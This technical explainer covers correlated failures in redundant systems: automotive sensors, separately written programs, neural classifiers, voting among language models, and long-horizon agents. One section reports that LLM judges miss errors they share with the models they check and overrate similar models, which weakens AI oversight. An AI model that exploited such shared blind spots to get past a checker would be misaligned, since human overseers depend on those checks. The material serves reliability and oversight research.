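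Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, describe a more general method for learning error rates from a fleet of cars without labels. They divide the problem into yes-or-no questions by asking whether a given area near the car contains an object at a given moment. The answer is unknown, but each of n sensors reports either an object or nothing, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of reports. The probability of each pattern is

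P(pattern) = p × P(pattern | object) + (1 − p) × P(pattern | no object),

where p is the probability that an object is present. The probabilities on the right depend on the sensors' detection and false-alarm rates and on how their errors are related. Bayesian estimation then finds the values that best explain how often each pattern occurs, taking prior assumptions into account.

Unlike capture–recapture, this method can include dependence, but the number of sensors limits what it can estimate. Two sensors produce four patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so they provide only three pieces of information. Even under independence, there are five unknowns: p, two detection rates and two false-alarm rates. Three sensors provide seven pieces of information for seven unknowns, leaving none to check the assumption of independence. Five sensors provide 31 for 11 unknowns. The extra information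 can be used to estimate dependence, but someone still has to choose the form of that dependence.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) found in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* that the method gave correct error rates on synthetic data if the statistical model described the dependence adequately. They say the main challenge is checking the model without a reference truth. If all five sensors miss a pedestrian, their output is the same as for an empty pavement, so different assumptions about shared misses can fit the data equally well.

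Results with real sensors have been mixed. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates for five sensors with labelled data and found that they were of the right order of magnitude but not exact. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied the method to driving data from Waymo, which develops automated cars. Their estimates could be close, but they changed with the choice of parameters. The method may be accurate enough to detect that one sensor in a fleet is getting worse, but it is too uncertain to support a claim about the joint miss rate, because its estimate of the rare cases in which every sensor fails is a guess.

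A limited amount of labelling gives a more precise estimate of the joint miss rate if annotators concentrate on known common causes. In the occlusion example, a random sample of 500 heavily occluded pedestrians, including those neither detector reported, would contain about 80 that both detectors missed. The joint miss rate in this group would then be 16%, give or take about 3 percentage points. Because the group makes up 2% of pedestrians, it would add 0.32 percentage points, give or take 0.06, to the overall joint miss rate. Annotators also need to label a random sample of the other pedestrians, in case the detectors share a weakness that nobody has thought of.

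## How strongly learned components fail together, and what reduces it

Developers often have to choose components before they have paired test results, but experiments on programs, image classifiers and language models give them some idea of what to expect. Components nearly always fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Redundancy can still help, and some ways of making components different help much more than others.

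### Programs written separately

In the best-known experiment, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, separately written programs failed together far more often than chance could explain. As Ron and colleagues describe it, students at two universities wrote the programs in Pascal without communicating. Each program read radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to pass 200 random test cases before the main test, and it failed a case if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's. Knight and Leveson's team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

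The rerun with AI coding agents shows how one shared fault can make many programs fail together. Some of the fifteen conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of these conditions, many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary if they form an obtuse triangle. The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. Using different programming languages didn't prevent this. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

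Voting does little against such a fault. If 18 of 48 programs have it, a randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of having it, and there is a 31% chance that at least two of a random trio do. Average failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio in large part because the trios outvoted one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs would have averaged 173 failures.

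More testing might have been cheaper than voting. An acceptance test of about 7,000 random cases instead of 200 would have had a 95% chance of exposing the shared fault. Clearer specifications and better training can also help, at least for human programmers. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which stable specifications, better training and a cleaner development process greatly reduced joint failures.

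### Image classifiers

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues measured the error correlation ρ between pairs of small neural networks, most with only two convolutional layers. They used two datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They varied whether the networks in each pair had the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, and averaged ten runs of every combination.

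Only the training data made much difference. The table compares pairs that shared all three with pairs that shared none. The last row is calculated from the other two rows using the formula for the joint error rate.

| | EMNIST, all shared | EMNIST, none shared | CIFAR10, all shared | CIFAR10, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation ρ | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Average error rate | 8.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
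| Both networks wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22.3% | 25.9% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered ρ but not the joint error rate, because the networks also became less accurate. The cause of the lower accuracy is unclear, since Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half of the available data to keep the comparison fair. A lower ρ doesn't help if it comes from extra errors that only one network makes.

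### Training networks to fail differently

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with an added loss term that penalizes shared mistakes. If the first network misreads the letter O as Q, the penalty is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the second network gives to Q. The penalty is 2.3 when q is 0.9 and only 0.1 when q is 0.1. The same rule applies with the networks' roles swapped, and a weight λ sets how much these penalties count relative to accuracy.

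The second network can lower the penalty by moving probability to O, as the developer wants, or by moving it to C or D. If it chooses C or D, both networks are still wrong, but they make different mistakes. A large λ also rewards disagreement on letters that really look like a Q, where the second network has no better evidence than the first.

A mild penalty, with λ at about 7.5, lowered ρ to around 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. The pair's combined answer came from adding the two networks' probabilities. At λ = 200, ρ fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. By the same formula, both networks would then be wrong on roughly 14% of the letters, about twice as many as without the penalty. Statistical tests still rejected independence at λ = 200.

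With five networks, a strong penalty (λ = 100) made the members very unequal, as one still reached 91% accuracy while another fell to 39%. Penalising ρ directly made it negative but improved the group less than the first penalty had. These results suggest using the joint error rate, rather than ρ, to decide when to stop.

### Different views of the same object

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, rotated them to five angles and trained one network on flat images from each angle. The average ρ was about 0.25. Single networks were right on 70% to 82% of the digits, and adding their probabilities raised accuracy to 89%. When five networks were given identical images of letters, adding their probabilities raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%.

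The two experiments used different datasets, so the change of view may not account for all of the difference. The difference is still consistent with the theory of difficulty functions, because a digit that is hard to read from one angle may be easy from another. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their results don't directly apply to cameras, LiDAR and radar, which differ from each other much more than five views of a digit do but can share causes of failure that the digits don't have.

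In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) ran three complete driving systems (Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot) through the same simulated driving scenario. They concluded that switching control to another system at the right moment can make up for an advanced system's weaknesses, even if the other system is less advanced. This is evidence that the systems' weaknesses do not fully overlap, but it doesn't provide a joint error rate. The simulation was also open-loop, meaning that a system's decisions did not affect what happened next.

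Majority voting is difficult with driving systems because two of them can plan different routes around a parked van and both be right. Fu and colleagues therefore propose a design called Daruma, which compares each system's planned path with what the other systems detect. An arbiter then gives control to the system with the best safety score. If none of the systems has detected a pedestrian behind the van, this comparison will not reveal the danger.

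### The same question and the same wrong answer

Two language models may fail on the same question without giving the same answer, because a model can usually give many wrong answers to a question, whereas a detector can miss a pedestrian in only one way.

Whether wrong models choose the same wrong answer can decide a vote, even when the number of wrong models stays the same. Suppose 15 models answer a question with four options and six are right. If the nine wrong models split evenly among the three wrong options, the right answer wins with six votes to three for each of the others. If eight of the nine choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses by eight votes to six.

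Identical errors also matter when developers use disagreement between models as a warning. If two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so the system can ask a person. The system gets no such warning when both models give the same wrong answer, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

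| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The random baseline is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. It is probably too low for both collections, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong option more often than chance.

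This measure doesn't include how often both models are wrong, which is also needed to estimate how often they give the same wrong answer. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and fail independently, both are wrong on 4%. If they agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer to 2.4% of all questions, compared with 1.3% if each chose at random among three wrong options. The rate is higher if they also tend to fail on the same questions.

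Choosing models from different companies reduced agreement only slightly. In a statistical model of the pairs, sharing a company raised agreement by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Sharing an architecture raised it by another 8 on HuggingFace. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. A buyer who wants models that make different errors therefore needs to compare their errors as well as their suppliers.

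### Whether better models make more similar errors

Kim and colleagues found that on HELM, models' accuracy had a larger effect on how often they made the same error than whether they came from the same company. Their figures imply that two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60% for two average models from different companies.

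Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, like Cohen's kappa, compares two models' observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

Here, agreement means choosing the same option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The observed agreement uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. For example, if one model is split 70–30 between two options and the other 60–40, their agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. The expected agreement is that of two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer, and each question has m options, it is

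a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Wrong answer keys might explain part of it, since accurate models that give the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

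By contrast, in a study of code, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. The average Z score, which is zero under independence, was 0.80 for programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.40 for those from two weaker models. The researchers suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share.

Both findings can be true. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. The Z score also counts failures on the same test, whether or not the wrong outputs match. Developers shouldn't assume that newer models will be either more or less independent on their own task, especially since all these experiments used models weaker than the best available in late 2026.

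### Models that check other models

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model checks another, because the checker misses the mistakes that both make. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on free-text answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

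Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases. Repeating a question can remove random slips but not a mistake that the model makes almost every time. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models sometimes shared these high-agreement errors.

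### How much voting still gains

Nogueira and colleagues measured how much dependence between programs weakens a majority vote. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the study included only programs that passed three basic tests. The average program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three programs and 91% for a vote of five.

They then divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

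effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of an independent vote − average reliability of its members).

The result was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Voting therefore achieved less than half of the improvement the product rule predicts, but it still removed about a quarter of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised reliability to roughly 95%.

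The simulated vote recorded only whether each program passed a test, so it treated all wrong outputs as if they were the same. A real vote that compares outputs might do somewhat better, since two correct programs could outvote three that each gave a different wrong output.

However, programs that fail in different patterns may still share an underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found that most of the programs ignored how values were arranged on a grid and relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size. Such programs could fail together more often on further tests.

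Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

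That conclusion is correct if a developer already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged only 74.6%, and the vote made over a third fewer errors than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. If the models had failed independently, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual improvement over the average model was about two fifths of what independence would have given, which is close to the figure for code even though the tasks are very different.

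Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they take to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if all the models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions. Even if some component is very likely to be right, that is useful only if the system can identify which one.

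### What a designer can change

Some kinds of diversity are easy to arrange but do very little to reduce joint failures. Nogueira and colleagues took votes among three programs and compared groups that shared a model, programming language or prompt style to groups that mixed them. The figures show the vote's effectiveness, which would be 1 under independence.

| What the three programs share or mix | Shared | Mixed |
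|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most. Running and maintaining several models is more expensive, but the larger risk is that the extra models are worse than the first. Mixing prompts adds almost no expense, but it barely helped, even though one prompt explicitly asked for unconventional solutions.

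Almeida and colleagues used 14 language models to write programs for three contest problems. Using different programming languages gave large gains in some of their comparisons, but almost two thirds of the Pascal programs for one problem failed every test or did not run. A rarely used language may make failures less alike mainly by adding new failures.

Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, has a similar drawback. At the highest setting, pairs of programs from the same temperature group failed 3.5 times less often than single programs on one problem and 4.7 times less often on another, but on the latter the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964. On the third problem, temperature had almost no effect.

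Almeida and colleagues also paired the models' programs with thousands written by people before language models were common. For one problem, they selected groups of programs that failed on an average of 1 in 10,000 inputs. A pair fails only if both programs do, so if failures were independent, pairs would fail 10,000 times less often than single programs. Pairs of human-written programs actually failed 168 times less often, pairs of model-written programs 3,345 times less often, and mixed pairs 6,342 times less often.

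The mixed pairs did well partly because people and models found different inputs difficult. On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, people's programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. In some groups, the programs in mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, as the theory of differing difficulty functions allows. But on another problem, mixed pairs of programs with an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000 improved reliability by a factor of only 407, compared with the factor of 100,000 expected from independent failures.

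These factors are larger than they would be for detectors, because many of the programs never failed. If 1 program in 200 has a fault, and all the faulty programs fail on exactly the same inputs, random pairs still fail 200 times less often than random single programs, because two faulty programs rarely end up in the same pair. Every camera and LiDAR detector misses some pedestrians, so a designer can't expect a similar benefit from pairing them.

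For perception, the evidence favours using different views or sensors over retraining the same network. This requires extra hardware, which the developer has to align and maintain, and may cause more false alarms. Separate training data is still worth considering if the second dataset adds cases that the first lacks. Splitting an existing dataset in two is unlikely to have this benefit, and it leaves each detector with less to learn from.

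Changing the task can also help. Fu and colleagues describe a driving design in which two channels each identify free road, and the car uses only the areas that both mark as free. Like braking whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, this reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Asking a language model to reason step by step is cheaper than adding a second model. In Ding's study, it reduced the share of wrong answers among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement results from 39% to 28%. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions, an effect developers can reduce by shuffling the options. Both changes are worth trying first, though neither makes the remaining errors independent.

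The pair of components with the lowest error correlation can be less reliable than another pair, or than one component alone. In the coding study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and gained the most from voting relative to what independence would predict. The most reliable combination was GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, at 97%, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Designers should compare the error rates of complete combinations and the best single component on the same demands.

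## Errors that pass from one component to the next or persist over time

The camera and LiDAR detectors do the same task side by side, but many components work in sequence. In an automated car, a detector may pass its results to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame, and the tracker may pass its own results to a planner, which decides whether to brake. The tracker and planner work on inputs that contain the errors of earlier components, so their error rates on clean test data can be a poor guide to their error rates in the car.

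### The chain rule

The probability that two components in sequence are both right is

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right | first right).

By the chain rule, the probability that two components are both right is the probability that the first is right times the probability that the second is right given that the first was. This holds however dependent the components are. A third component adds another factor, the probability that it is right given that the first two were. The product rule replaces the conditional probability with the success rate from the second component's own test. Testers usually supply clean inputs for that test, such as pedestrian positions marked by hand.

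The second component may also make up for an error by the first. If only the final output matters,

P(system right) = P(first right) × P(system right | first right) + P(first wrong) × P(system right | first wrong).

Suppose a detector is right about 95% of pedestrians, and a planner responds correctly to 98% of them when it receives clean inputs. The product rule gives 93.1% for the system, but the true figure could be higher or lower. The planners in these two invented cases have the same test result:

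- A tolerant planner slows down whenever anything unidentified is near the road. It keeps its 98% when the detector is right and still responds correctly to 60% of the pedestrians the detector gets wrong. The system reaches 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 96.1%.
- A sensitive planner copes badly with positions that jump about from frame to frame. It responds correctly to only 93% of pedestrians when the detector's output is correct but noisy, and to 10% when the output is wrong. The system reaches 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 88.9%.

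If the system needed both components and the planner's 2% error rate applied in the car, the system would fail on 5% to 7% of pedestrians, however dependent the failures were. Both systems fall outside this range. The system with the tolerant planner fails on 3.9%, because it can succeed without a correct detection. The system with the sensitive planner fails on 11.1%, because noise pushes the planner's error rate well above 2%. Even bounds that allow for any dependence can be wrong if a component's error rate was measured on inputs unlike those it receives in the system.

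### Testing a component on real upstream outputs

An integration test measures these conditional rates. Testers run the planner on reference inputs, then on outputs recorded from the real detector, and finally on inputs with errors they have injected. They use the same pedestrians each time, so they can compare the results pair by pair. For the sensitive planner, the first two runs might give these counts:

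| | Pedestrians | Planner fails on reference inputs | Planner fails on detector outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 9,500 | 190 | 665 |
| Detector wrong | 500 | 10 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 1,115 |

About 60% of the failures on real outputs occur when the detector has passed its own test, so improving the detector's success rate on that test would not remove them. The developer has to make the planner less sensitive to the detector's errors or make the test stricter, for example by lowering the maximum position error it allows.

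The reference run also helps separate errors that the detector passes on from demands that are hard for both components. Here the planner fails on 2% of reference inputs in both rows. If the planner had failed with perfect inputs on 50 of the 500 pedestrians the detector got wrong, those pedestrians would probably be difficult for a reason other than the detector's error, such as stepping out too close to the car.

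Recorded outputs contain few errors of any one kind, so testers also inject errors. Testers can delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, move one to the side or delay the whole list of objects. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues injected six types of error into the information that a simulated car's perception passes to its control software. They ran 9,661 simulations with errors and 8,695 without, in which cars drove through cross-traffic at an intersection with no traffic lights. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the cars closer to other vehicles but didn't significantly raise the odds of hitting them.

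Results like these show which errors the control software tolerates in one scenario. They don't provide a system error rate, because the testers choose how often each error occurs. Injected errors may also be easier to handle than real ones. A tester can delete any pedestrian at random, but a real detector is more likely to miss one behind a parked van, when the planner has the least time to recover. Comparing the planner's success rate after injected misses with its rate after the few real misses in the recordings would help show whether the injected ones are easier.

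Recordings also don't change in response to the planner's actions. If the planner brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the car's sensors would capture the rest of the scene from different positions, so the recorded detections would no longer apply.

### Perception error models

A perception error model avoids this problem by standing in for the sensors and detection software in a simulation. At each moment it takes the true positions of the simulated objects and returns a list that a real perception system might have produced, with some objects missing and others in slightly wrong places. The planner responds to this list, the simulated car moves, and the model produces the next list from the new positions. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

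PEM(W) ≈ W + E,

where W is the set of true objects and E is the error.

They fitted their models to nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each. They replayed the raw sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and matched each object it reported to a labelled object within 10 metres. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and each zone into four levels of visibility. For every combination of zone and visibility, they estimated seven numbers. Two give the probability that the software detects an object, depending on whether it detected the same object a moment earlier. The other five describe a normally distributed error in the object's distance and direction. They gave zones with little data values close to those of neighbouring zones.

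Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for the camera, for LiDAR, and for all the sensors together, including radar. They then ran Apollo with each model 500 times in each of three simulated scenarios. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as severe as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | LiDAR | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
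| A pedestrian walks into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slower vehicle is ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the danger. Its positions were so inaccurate that Apollo did not predict the collision. This is an extreme case of the sensitive planner's problem, because most of the camera model's outputs counted as detections but were not good enough to act on. The camera model did better in the combined scenario than with the pedestrian alone because the vehicle ahead had already made the car slow down.

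The zeros in 500 runs give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%, and that bound covers only failures the model can produce. The model never reports an object that isn't there, so the simulations don't test how the car reacts to phantom objects. It also simulates detection separately for each object, so two pedestrians behind the same van would be no more likely to be missed together than two pedestrians with similarly poor visibility in different places. If such dependence matters, testers have to add it themselves.

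It is better to fit one model to the sensors' combined output than to run separate camera and LiDAR models. Separate models would miss pedestrians independently within each zone and visibility level, which builds in the independence assumption that the test should check.

### When perception is late and the driving policy fails

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) applies the chain rule to whole periods of driving. The simulated car has a perception component, which may notice a hazard late, and a driving policy, which includes the planner and its safety monitors. The car moves between eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second, and whether there is a hazard for which it must brake. The rates of movement between states come from recordings of human drivers. The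 driving policy's failure rate depends on whether perception notices the hazard in time or late.

The calculated probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, was over 3% with perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in every hazardous state. It was about 0.2% with perception that initially overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and a policy that failed only after late detections.

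In their last set of experiments, Popov and colleagues varied the policy's failure rates after timely and late detection, as well as the probability of overlooking a hazard. Only the failure rate after timely detection made a noticeable difference. The other two mattered little because the chain rule multiplies them together. Perception overlooked at most 1 hazard in 10,000, and the policy's failure rate after late detection was at most 10⁻³, so their product was at most 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the 10⁻⁵ failure rate after timely detection.

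This result depends on numbers that Popov and colleagues assumed because they had no data. They say that even one overlooked hazard in 1,000 is probably very optimistic for real perception systems. If perception overlooked 1% of hazards and the other rates stayed at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, late and timely detections would contribute about equally to the risk. The last experiments also assume that no accident happens before the car notices the hazard. The model is therefore more useful for showing which conditional rates a developer needs to measure than for ranking perception against the driving policy.

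### Errors that last

A detection is late when the detector misses several frames in a row, and the probability of such a run also follows the chain rule. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses five given frames in a row is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. But if 90% of misses are followed by another miss, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or 0.66%, which is about 66 million times higher.

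Misses usually persist, because the conditions that cause them persist. In 2017, Berk and colleagues wrote that the effects of, for example, a low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects little light can last for several seconds. Since an error in a single frame seldom matters, they proposed measuring how often runs of errors occur instead of how often single frames contain an error.

Let λ₁ be the rate at which runs of at least one miss occur, λ₂ the rate for runs of at least two, and so on. If t is the time between frames, then

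λ₁ = P(no miss) × P(miss | no miss in the previous frame) / t

λⱼ = λⱼ₋₁ × P(another miss | j − 1 misses in a row so far).

The next table gives the results of these formulas for the two detectors above, at 20 frames per second. Each detector misses 1% of frames, and the rates are per hour with a pedestrian in view.

| Length of run | Independent misses | 90% of misses followed by another |
|---|---|---|
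| At least 1 frame | 713 per hour | 72 per hour |
| At least 2 frames | 7.1 per hour | 65 per hour |
| At least 5 frames | 1 in 140,000 hours | 47 per hour |
| At least 9 frames | Practically never | 31 per hour |

The tracker that Salay and colleagues studied dropped an object after nine consecutive missed frames. For a tracker like this, the detector with persistent misses would be far more dangerous, although it has the same error rate per frame and a tenth as many separate runs of misses.

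The right value of j is the number of consecutive misses that leaves the car too little time to stop. Long runs are rarer than short ones, so estimating their rate takes more data. A pedestrian whom the detector has missed for a second is probably hidden, so the next miss is more likely than it was at the start of the run. A simple two-state model leaves out this increase because it uses only how often one miss follows another and assumes that this probability stays the same throughout a run.

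For example, suppose 90% of runs of misses are brief flickers in which each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and 10% are occlusions in which the chance is 98%. About 4.5% of runs would then last at least 40 frames, or two seconds. A two-state model with the same average run length would predict only 0.2%. Fitting separate models for visible and hidden pedestrians, as Piazzoni and colleagues did, reduces this underestimate.

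Persistent errors also affect redundant detectors. Suppose the camera and LiDAR each miss 1% of frames, independently of each other, and 90% of each detector's misses are followed by a miss in the next frame. Both miss the same frame 0.01% of the time. When they do, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that both miss the next frame too. Runs of at least five joint misses then occur about once every 1.7 hours that a pedestrian is in view. Multiplying the miss probabilities across frames as well as detectors would lead to the wrong conclusion that such runs almost never happen.

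### Agents that work in many steps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as editing files and running commands. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so an agent behaves like a long chain in which the same component appears again and again. The simplest estimate of its success rate is pⁿ, where p is the probability of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

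H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 99%, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At p = 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy allows much longer tasks. This calculation assumes that p stays constant, that steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the task. Experiments have cast doubt on all three assumptions.

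Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately easy task to test whether p stays constant. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The researchers also measured accuracy on individual turns, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so that an early mistake didn't make every later turn wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the task went on.

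To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. This is an integration test with injected errors in which the model itself is the upstream component. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models performed well with a long history if it was correct, but still made more mistakes when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the old answers from the input helped other models.

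### What success rates on real tasks show

Most of the evidence on real software tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. If the agent had a constant chance of failing for every minute of human work, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was 4 to 6 times as long, so success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts.

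*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that a constant failure rate describes the data reasonably well, and that this would mean agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Toby Ord, who wrote the 2025 paper, changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

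Zhao shows that the curve of success against task length alone cannot support either conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent fails hard tasks even when they are fairly short, while easy ones keep its success rate up at greater lengths. The curve can therefore flatten as if the failure rate were declining, even if the rate is constant or rising within every task. Mixing flickers and occlusions has the same effect on runs of missed frames.

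Running each task more than once helps separate these explanations. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of similar difficulty, so the probability that both one-hour attempts succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If both attempts succeed more often than that, the failure rate must rise with task length.

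Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's results and found no model with clear evidence of a declining rate. In the earlier set, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested a rising rate for all five of the most capable models. In the later set, nine of the ten most capable models showed a rising rate across all tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate might also just mean that tasks become difficult for an agent faster than they become time-consuming for people. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

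The shape of the curve matters most at high success rates, which are hard to measure. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. On a curve Zhao uses as an illustration, the 80% horizon is 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the agent would reach 99% on tasks of about two minutes. Developers who need a 99% success rate should therefore measure it on tasks as long as those they intend to give the agent, instead of extrapolating from tasks it completes half the time.

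### Recovery from mistakes

An agent can also notice a mistake and correct it. Its success rate is then

P(success) = P(no mistake) + P(mistake) × P(success | mistake).

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed despite a mistake, using 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. At that rate, an agent with a 50% chance of avoiding mistakes would succeed 65% of the time, assuming it always succeeds when it makes none.

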